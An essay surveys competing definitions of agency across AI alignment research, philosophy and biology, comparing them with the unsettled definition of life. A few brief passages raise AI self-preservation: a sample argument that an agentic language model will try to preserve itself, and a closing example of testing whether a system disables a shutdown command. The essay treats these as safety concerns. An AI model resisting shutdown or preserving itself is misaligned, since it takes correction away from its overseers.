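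Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether looking inside a system avoids these difficulties. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell which task a network had learned from its parameters, the numbers fixed by training. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no recognisable trace. The experiment is a poor guide to more capable systems, because networks that sort data points do not plan or pursue anything. It also examined parameters, whereas the work they were criticising had examined a system's activity while it was running.

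Rajcic and Søgaard recommend replacing measurement with realistic simulations, in which researchers observe what AI systems do without first deciding what goals they have. They do not reject existing measures altogether, and the two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests. MacDermott and colleagues had already described MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and warned that a lack of evidence does not mean a lack of goals. But they still hoped to distinguish true goals from spurious ones, whereas Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is a single right answer.

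### A diluted word and some new definitions

While these researchers were debating measures, companies were selling "agents". Bent argues that the word is no longer useful, much as Wooldridge and Jennings had feared. At one AI conference, one paper used "agents" for several language models connected to make medical decisions, and another used it for players trained to play hide and seek. Anthropic describes agents as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, while the software company LangChain requires only that a language model decide the control flow of an application. A test designed for one kind of agent may therefore be meaningless for another.

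Bent proposes three requirements for anything called an agent. It must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep a record of the state of its environment between interactions. Basic chatbots and thermostats do not qualify. Systems that do can score differently on five dimensions, such as autonomy and the complexity of their goals. Bent calls the result "agenticness" and leaves "agency" to philosophers. This would make papers easier to compare, but it does not address what agency is. Bent's requirements are also another list, and readers still have to interpret its terms "meaningfully" and "persistently".

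Business use of the term "agency" has moved further from the older debate. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, call the industry's sense of the word watered down, but they define "agentic AI" as a way of delivering software that carries out several steps within a company. They accept that this definition excludes a robot exploring the deep sea, however independent it is.

Adlam and colleagues instead chose a demanding definition, which thermostats and bacteria do not meet. An agent must build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely results of different actions, and reliably choose the action with the highest expected utility. Their example is someone deciding whether to walk to work. If getting wet is worth −10, exercise is worth +5 and the chance of rain is 0.8, then walking is worth 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and the person should take the bus if that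 is worth more.

Adlam and colleagues used their definition to argue that a purely quantum system cannot be an agent. Comparing actions requires copies of one's model of the world, and quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. The argument depends on the definition, because a system that followed a fixed rule or simply maintained itself would not need such copies. They recognise this and do not claim that theirs is the only correct notion of agency.

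In 2026 Wilson and colleagues proposed three criteria for agency, drawn from the philosophy of action. An agent's actions must come from its own beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and be explainable to an observer in those terms. They built simple agents that can check a cue before choosing between the arms of a T-shaped maze, where one arm has cheese and the other a shock. To measure agency, they used empowerment, the amount of information a system's actions can carry about what it will observe next. Empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, if three actions reliably lead to three different observations, and zero if they all lead to the same one.

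Empowerment measures how much control a system has, not whether it has goals. A system that chose among the three actions at random could have 1.6 bits of empowerment, but its MEG would be zero. The third criterion is also an odd condition for agency, because it depends partly on how well observers understand the system. A large language model might act on something like beliefs and desires that nobody can yet trace.

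Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, defines an agent by four parts: a goal, a memory, a set of possible actions and observations, and a "policy generator" that works out what to do while the system is running. Foster treats the policy generator as the most important part, and contrasts agents with ordinary programs, whose behaviour programmers specify in advance. Under this definition, a language model that answers each question separately is not an agent, because it has no memory and does not pursue goals from one exchange to the next. The same model becomes part of an agent when someone gives it a lasting goal, a memory and tools.

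Foster's definition suits the systems that companies now build, and Foster offers it as a working definition for computer scientists, not a general account of agency. It excludes software that follows fixed rules to keep a computer system in a desired state, roughly as a thermostat does for a room. It also seems to exclude most chess programs, because Foster requires an agent to cope without a complete model of its task, and designers can give a chess program all the rules.

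## Whether definitions of agency should be expected to converge

Definitions of agency disagree about thermostats, bacteria and chess programs, much as definitions of life disagree about viruses and Tierra's programs. People have been trying to define life for far longer, without success, so one might expect the attempts to define agency to fail too. Set out in steps, this argument from precedent is:

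1. Definitions of life have not converged. Researchers have neither moved towards one definition nor shown that several are equivalent.
2. The causes are lasting features of the question, such as its borderline cases and the number of disciplines that ask it.
3. Agency has the same features.
4. Researchers who study agency have no advantage that outweighs them.
5. Definitions of agency will therefore probably not converge either.

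Definitions of life have not converged, but the reason is less certain. Machery attributes the failure to the differing aims of disciplines, which no discovery would remove, while Cleland attributes it to the lack of a theory of life, which biologists might one day develop. If Cleland is right, the failure is weak evidence that definitions of agency won't converge, unless a theory of agency is equally far off.

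### Is confusion about agency like confusion about life?

Wyeth (2026) compares agency with life in *We are confused about agency*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The title is a common saying among people who work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. They use it to argue for delaying advanced AI until the mathematics is better. Wyeth is about 65 per cent confident that "confused" is the wrong word. Biologists know some general principles of life, such as evolution, some common features, such as DNA, and some limits set by thermodynamics. They also know that organisms work in many different ways, a few of which are still puzzling. Wyeth expects agency to be similar, with many mechanisms that solve common problems under shared limits.

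This version of the comparison is hopeful because biology has done well without an agreed definition of life. One commenter objected that people could have said the same of biology before Darwin. Naturalists then knew a lot about species but lacked the idea that explains them. Even in 1900, biologists did not know that genes regulate one another in networks, and they could not have known what they were missing. Wyeth replied that the study of agency is probably more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800, but admitted not knowing the history well enough to be sure.

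A major theory of agency may still emerge, even though we already have useful principles. But such a theory could explain a great deal without settling which systems are agents, just as Darwin's theory transformed biology and biologists still disagree about what life is.

Another commenter compared the situation to physics before Einstein. The standard theory of agents is expected utility maximisation, in which an agent chooses whatever has the best average outcome by its own values. The commenter thought that anomalies in this theory point to a better theory. Wyeth replied that the existing theory works well for ideal agents, and saw no reason to expect an elegant theory of bounded agents, meaning real ones with limited time and memory. A third participant argued that a theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits are relaxed. Wyeth pointed out that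 this describes what such a theory would be like if it existed, but doesn't show that it exists. The two sides still had different prior expectations, and neither had much evidence to change them.

### Is agency a natural kind?

In the post *Agency is not a natural kind*, Beard argues that a natural kind needs either a clear boundary or a clear property that things have to different degrees, and that agency has neither. Beard's view is modelled on the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit held that questions about whether someone is still the same person are really questions about other facts, such as how their memories and intentions connect over time. Beard thinks that questions about a system's agency are likewise questions about how it makes decisions and acts on them. The word "agency" summarises those facts well enough when people talk about each other, but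 it may mislead them about AI.

One commenter asked which notion of a natural kind Beard had in mind, since agency would qualify if every category useful in science counts. Beard conceded that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either. Another commenter argued that evolution and reinforcement learning (training by reward) both tend to produce agents, and that this makes agency a natural concept. Beard agreed that both are likely to produce some goal-directedness, though perhaps imperfect.

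If two such different processes keep producing systems with similar abilities, something may be causing those abilities to occur together, and agency could be what Boyd called a homeostatic property cluster. Researchers could then discover why the features of agents cluster, even if no sharp line separates agents from everything else.

Philosophers of action have considered an argument similar to the argument from precedent. Elijah Millgram argued that "agent", like "game", is a family resemblance concept, mainly because every interesting claim about what all agents do turned out to have exceptions. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, suggested that Millgram could base a pessimistic induction on these failures, concluding that no analysis of agency is likely to work because none has so far. Walden then rejected the induction on the grounds that if agents are as varied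 as Millgram thinks, they are too varied to generalise about.

This seems to mistake the subject of the induction, which is attempts to define agency, not agents themselves. Someone who has watched a hundred attempts to square the circle fail has some reason to doubt the next one, even without understanding why they failed. But past failures are better evidence when the new attempt resembles the old ones, and the argument from precedent relies on failures to define life, not agency.

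Walden's own view is that agency is "essentially contested", as art is. Artists keep changing what counts as art, though an audience has to be able to recognise the result. Similarly, people keep inventing new ways to live, which succeed only if others recognise them, so the nature of agency is never settled. This would prevent definitions of agency from converging, but for a reason that does not apply to life, since bacteria do not revise what it is to be alive. Walden is also writing about human beings who choose how to live, so a researcher who wants to know whether a simulated mouse is pursuing cheese can ignore this argument.

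### Borderline cases and different disciplines

Agency has borderline cases. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, someone asked which items on a long list were agents. A commenter, apparently Wyeth, replied that an ant swarm, a nematode worm, the company Amazon and the language model Claude were agents, but that evolution by natural selection was not. The commenter called a thermostat a very weak agent or none at all, and said that treating the United Kingdom as an agent is only sometimes useful. They also described agents as "an empirical cluster" of things that learn and plan, and doubted that a sharp definition exists.

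Borderline cases need not prevent agreement, because people can agree that a case is borderline. A worse problem for agency is that its definitions also disagree about cases that look clear. Nearly every definition of life includes elephants and oak trees, but definitions of agency disagree about bacteria and expert chess programs. Humans are probably the only example of agents that everyone accepts.

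Machery's dilemma also applies to agency. The everyday concept has to be drawn from how people talk about each other, and it may not have a definition. To define a scientific concept, one has to choose a science. *A Phylogeny of Agents* uses the example of an ant colony. The colony adapts when food moves, so most definitions would count it as some kind of agent. But an economist might see a market in which individual ants respond to prices, and researchers in other fields would see something else.

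According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), the law already recognises artificial persons, chiefly corporations, so the legal controversy is over what non-human agency implies for moral and legal status, rather than whether it exists. Some philosophers reserve a higher kind of agency for beings that can reflect on their own desires. In an example from *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a dog eats when it is hungry, whereas a person can ask why they eat under stress and decide to stop. Adlam and colleagues accept that different fields may need different concepts.

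The different purposes of these fields matter because the fields are not all studying one underlying thing, as they would be with water. A court deciding who must pay compensation, for example, is not trying to discover what bacteria and corporations have in common. Machery's argument about disciplines therefore applies to agency at least as well as it does to life.

### DiFrisco's objection

People disagree about whether biology needs the concept of agency at all. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, explained his doubts in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026). He holds that the word "agency" gets its meaning from how people talk about intentions, beliefs and deliberation, and that it is unclear how to apply the word where there are none. Organisms do pursue goals, but natural selection adapted them to do so. DiFrisco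 thinks the further claim that organisms devise their own goals can be tested only in organisms that can report their mental states.

DiFrisco and Richard Gawne set out the case in 2025 in *Biological agency: a concept without a research program*. Its targets included work by the biologist Sonia Sultan, who believes that agency can help to predict and explain what organisms do. DiFrisco and Gawne think this is circular. If agency is the capacity to act in ways that serve an organism's goals, then saying that a hare escaped a fox "because of its agency" adds nothing to saying that it acted in a way that served its goals. Sultan replies that they have misunderstood the proposal, which involves no conscious desire or intention, and that the claim that agency is widespread is a testable hypothesis.

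Experiments can address part of DiFrisco's complaint. An experimenter can move the cheese and see whether a mouse changes direction, which tests whether it has the goal without relying on self-report. But this does not show where the goal came from, and DiFrisco doubted whether organisms devise their own. The philosopher Samir Okasha has a similar worry, that "agency" is often just a fancy name for flexible behaviour, which biologists already study.

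If DiFrisco persuaded other biologists to stop using the term "agency", definitions of it might converge more easily, because AI researchers would have one fewer discipline to agree with.

### Defining life by agency and agency by life

Several contributors to the *What Lives?* survey defined life partly in terms of agency. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025) calls the agency of organisms "a major distinction between the living and the inert". Other researchers define agency in terms of life. Enactivists, who trace the mind to the activity of organisms, base their account of agency on biological organisation. *A Matter of Time* describes a tradition, running from Maturana and Varela to Moreno, in which agency is an irreducible feature that appears once matter crosses some fuzzy biological threshold.

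Anyone who defined life by agency and agency by life would be reasoning in a circle. To find out whether a laboratory-made cell was alive, they would first have to know whether it was an agent, which would depend on whether it was alive. Even people who only define agency by life cannot settle what agents are until they settle what life is. For them, the failure to define life directly prevents agreement about agency, as well as being a precedent for it.

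Sometimes a definition of agency can easily be made independent of the definition of life. In 2022 Sultan and two colleagues defined biological agency as a system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to conditions. Quanta's version adds the word "living" before "system". Without that word, Grey Walter's mechanical tortoises might count as agents, since they recharged their own batteries. Biologists who dislike that result would have to put "living" back in or find some other difference between the machines and real tortoises.

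*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) sets separate conditions for life and agency. A living system must maintain itself and persist. An agent must also be able to act so that its different choices would reliably lead to different results outside it. Many organisms persist with little such control, and many machines have it but cannot maintain themselves. The causal test and MEG avoid the circularity more completely, because neither refers to life or self-maintenance.

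But Kagan and colleagues argue that definitions based only on behaviour are circular in their own way. If researchers infer agency from behaviour alone, behaviour becomes the criterion for agency, and they cannot tell a real agent from a good imitation. This would not trouble a follower of Dennett, for whom success in predicting behaviour is enough. This disagreement is about what a definition should capture, and it resembles the dispute between Boden and the defenders of strong artificial life.

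### Advantages that researchers on agency may have

Biologists know only one example of life, but engineers can build as many artificial agents as they like. Engineers can choose what to reward a simulated mouse for, then check whether a proposed test finds the right goal. They can also inspect every number inside a trained network.

But artificial life researchers had much the same advantage. They could inspect and rerun Tierra, Echo and Geb and still disagree about whether any of these systems was alive, because data about a program cannot settle what "alive" should cover. Similarly, people who know exactly how a thermostat works disagree about whether it is an agent. The examples may also be less varied than they seem. Many of today's software agents use language models trained on human writing, so features they share may come from that writing, just as organisms may share features only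 because they have a common ancestor.

A second possible advantage is that agency already has a body of mathematics. In the best-known result, published in the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, it chooses as if it were maximising the average value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. One condition is completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

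People often defend such conditions by arguing that anyone who violates them can lose out through a series of trades. Beard replies that avoiding such losses does not require completeness. Suppose someone cannot rank being a good writer against being a good lawyer, or being a good lawyer against being a slightly worse writer. They might leave writing for law, then leave law for a slightly worse career in writing, and end up worse off. They can avoid this loss without ranking writing against law if they change careers only when the new one is definitely better than the one they have.

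The theorem describes how an agent with certain preferences chooses, not which things are agents. Almost any behaviour maximises something. A commenter on Wyeth's post asked how anyone could rule out that physics itself is an agent, since a thrown ball follows a path that minimises a quantity called action (strictly, makes it stationary). Orseau and colleagues would answer that the goal predicts the ball's path no better than the ordinary laws of motion do. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on their definition, not on the theorem.

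The third possible advantage is that alignment researchers may form a single discipline with a single purpose, and Machery allowed that a single discipline might converge. So far the evidence is mixed. Researchers at Google DeepMind helped produce the agent-or-device calculation, the causal test, MEG and the argument that agency depends on a frame. They had similar training and concerns, yet their definitions still differ. But MEG was an attempt to correct faults in the causal test, which is how a field might begin to converge, and all this work appeared within about seven years.

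Alignment researchers may not have a single purpose either. Some want to predict which systems will be dangerous, some want to design systems that accept correction, and some want to advise regulators. Agreeing on a definition might not end their disagreements. Abel and colleagues expect agency to depend on a choice of frame, regardless of how the debate over its definition turns out.

### How other concepts were settled

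Definitions of life have not converged, but definitions of some other concepts have, so life is only one precedent for agency. In the 1930s, mathematicians wanted to define exactly which functions a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church proposed a definition based on rewriting formulas, and Alan Turing proposed one based on an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Mathematicians proved that these very different definitions picked out the same functions. The equivalence alone did not persuade everyone. Kurt Gödel doubted Church's proposal until he saw Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating.

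The existing formal definitions of agency disagree about particular cases, so they cannot converge in this way without changes. For example, a mouse that always goes right out of habit, in a place where the cheese is usually on the right, scores high on MEG for pursuing cheese. But it fails the causal test if it would keep going right after the cheese had moved for good. Measuring MEG in altered environments would bring the two definitions closer, but nobody has shown that this would make them equivalent.

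A theory settled the definition of temperature. Early thermometers contained different liquids, and even when calibrated to agree at two fixed points, they disagreed slightly in between, and nobody could say which liquid was right. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to propose a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. Physicists now define temperature T by 1/T = dS/dE, where S is a system's entropy, E is its energy, and everything else, such as volume, is held fixed. Cleland hopes a theory will settle the definition of life in the same way. But thermometers already agreed fairly well about which things were hotter before there was such a theory, and measures of agency do not yet agree that well.

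Doctors settled the definition of death, in part, by choosing a criterion. Ventilators could keep a patient's heart and lungs working after the brain had stopped, so hospitals had to know when they could end treatment or remove organs for transplant. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed criteria for brain death, and many countries adopted some version of the idea, but the versions differ. American law refers to the whole brain, while British doctors test the brainstem. A regulator could likewise choose a criterion for "AI agent" for a particular law, without settling the definition for biologists or even for regulators elsewhere.

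The definition of intelligence is also still unsettled. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions and proposed a formal one, which scores an agent by how well it does across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. Critics dispute the choices behind this definition. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes a pluralist view on which even such an abstract measure depends on assumptions about what is worth achieving. Pluralists judge each system in its own surroundings, so nearly every surviving organism counts as intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes much. They would rather ask how dangerous, efficient or innovative a system is.

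Intelligence is probably the closest of the four to agency, because many of the same people study both and the definitions often involve goals. If so, disagreement about agency could last a long time without stopping research, since AI systems have become far more capable while their developers disagreed about what intelligence is.

### What disagreement would cost

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that using one term in several senses wastes researchers' time and money. For agency, the greater danger may be that switching between senses produces bad arguments. Walden describes critics who make this charge against philosophers who try to derive moral rules from the nature of agency. The critics say these philosophers use a very broad sense of "agency" to show that nobody can avoid being an agent, then switch to a narrower sense to show that agents must follow certain rules.

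Arguments about AI can go wrong in the same way, when the meaning of "agent" changes partway through. Someone might argue that a language model is an agent because it makes plans and uses tools, then conclude that it will try to preserve itself because agents do. Someone else might argue that a program has no goals of its own, so it is not an agent and therefore not dangerous.

Researchers can avoid much of this without agreeing on a definition. One option on the encyclopedia's list is to divide a concept into labeled types, such as "metabolic life" and "evolutionary life". A paper on AI could specify that a system passes the causal test, or that it maintains itself. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) distinguishes kinds and levels of agency before discussing the risks of AI systems that have it. Labels help less in a law or contract, where someone eventually has to decide whether a particular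 system is covered.

Agreeing on a definition too early could also do harm. In a story Beard tells, the physicist Leo Szilard advised workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. The advice made the workers more careful without affecting the uranium. But AI systems learn from what people write, so describing them as relentlessly pursuing goals might help make them do so. A commenter replied that companies have strong economic reasons to build goal-directed systems whatever safety researchers call them. Both claims can be true, and these incentives give researchers a reason to study goal-directed systems even if Beard is right about the wording.

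### Measuring properties or finding a theory first

Wyeth thinks safety researchers need answers to narrower questions, such as how to read what an AI system knows or how to build one that reliably lets people correct it, rather than a general account of agency. The person who called agents an empirical cluster also preferred to discuss the safety-relevant properties of particular systems and set the edge cases aside.

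Some of the commenters thought this was a mistake, mainly because a system that can change itself could later lose a reassuring property that researchers measure today. To know which properties will last, they argued, researchers would need a general theory to tell what is fundamental to a mind and what is not. One commenter compared AI safety to rocketry when engineers had little more than the basic rocket equation and were a long way from a Moon landing.

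Wyeth answered that it is often easier to design one thing that works predictably than to check an arbitrary one. For example, programmers can write programs that they can prove correct, although no method can verify every possible program. This is a good reply if engineers design an AI system in that way. It is less reassuring about today's systems, because developers train them and often cannot explain how they work.

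Another commenter wanted the clarity of nuclear engineers, who can calculate a power plant's output and predict how it might fail. But that clarity comes from a theory of nuclear reactions, not from a definition of "power plant". The commenters have a fair case that safety requires a better theory of how agents work, but that does not mean researchers must first agree on which things are agents. In Carleton University's *Common Agent Theory* (2026), a researcher hopes that a common theory of agents will grow gradually from many people's contributions, as theories do in other sciences. Such a theory might eventually supply a definition, as the theory of heat did for temperature.

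Measuring particular properties does not avoid every dispute about definitions. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether anyone can measure "goal-directedness" objectively, even though the term sounds more precise than "agency". Narrower questions, such as whether a system disables a command to shut down, are easier to settle. Engineers need to know the answer before releasing the system, and they can agree on it without agreeing on whether the system is an agent.
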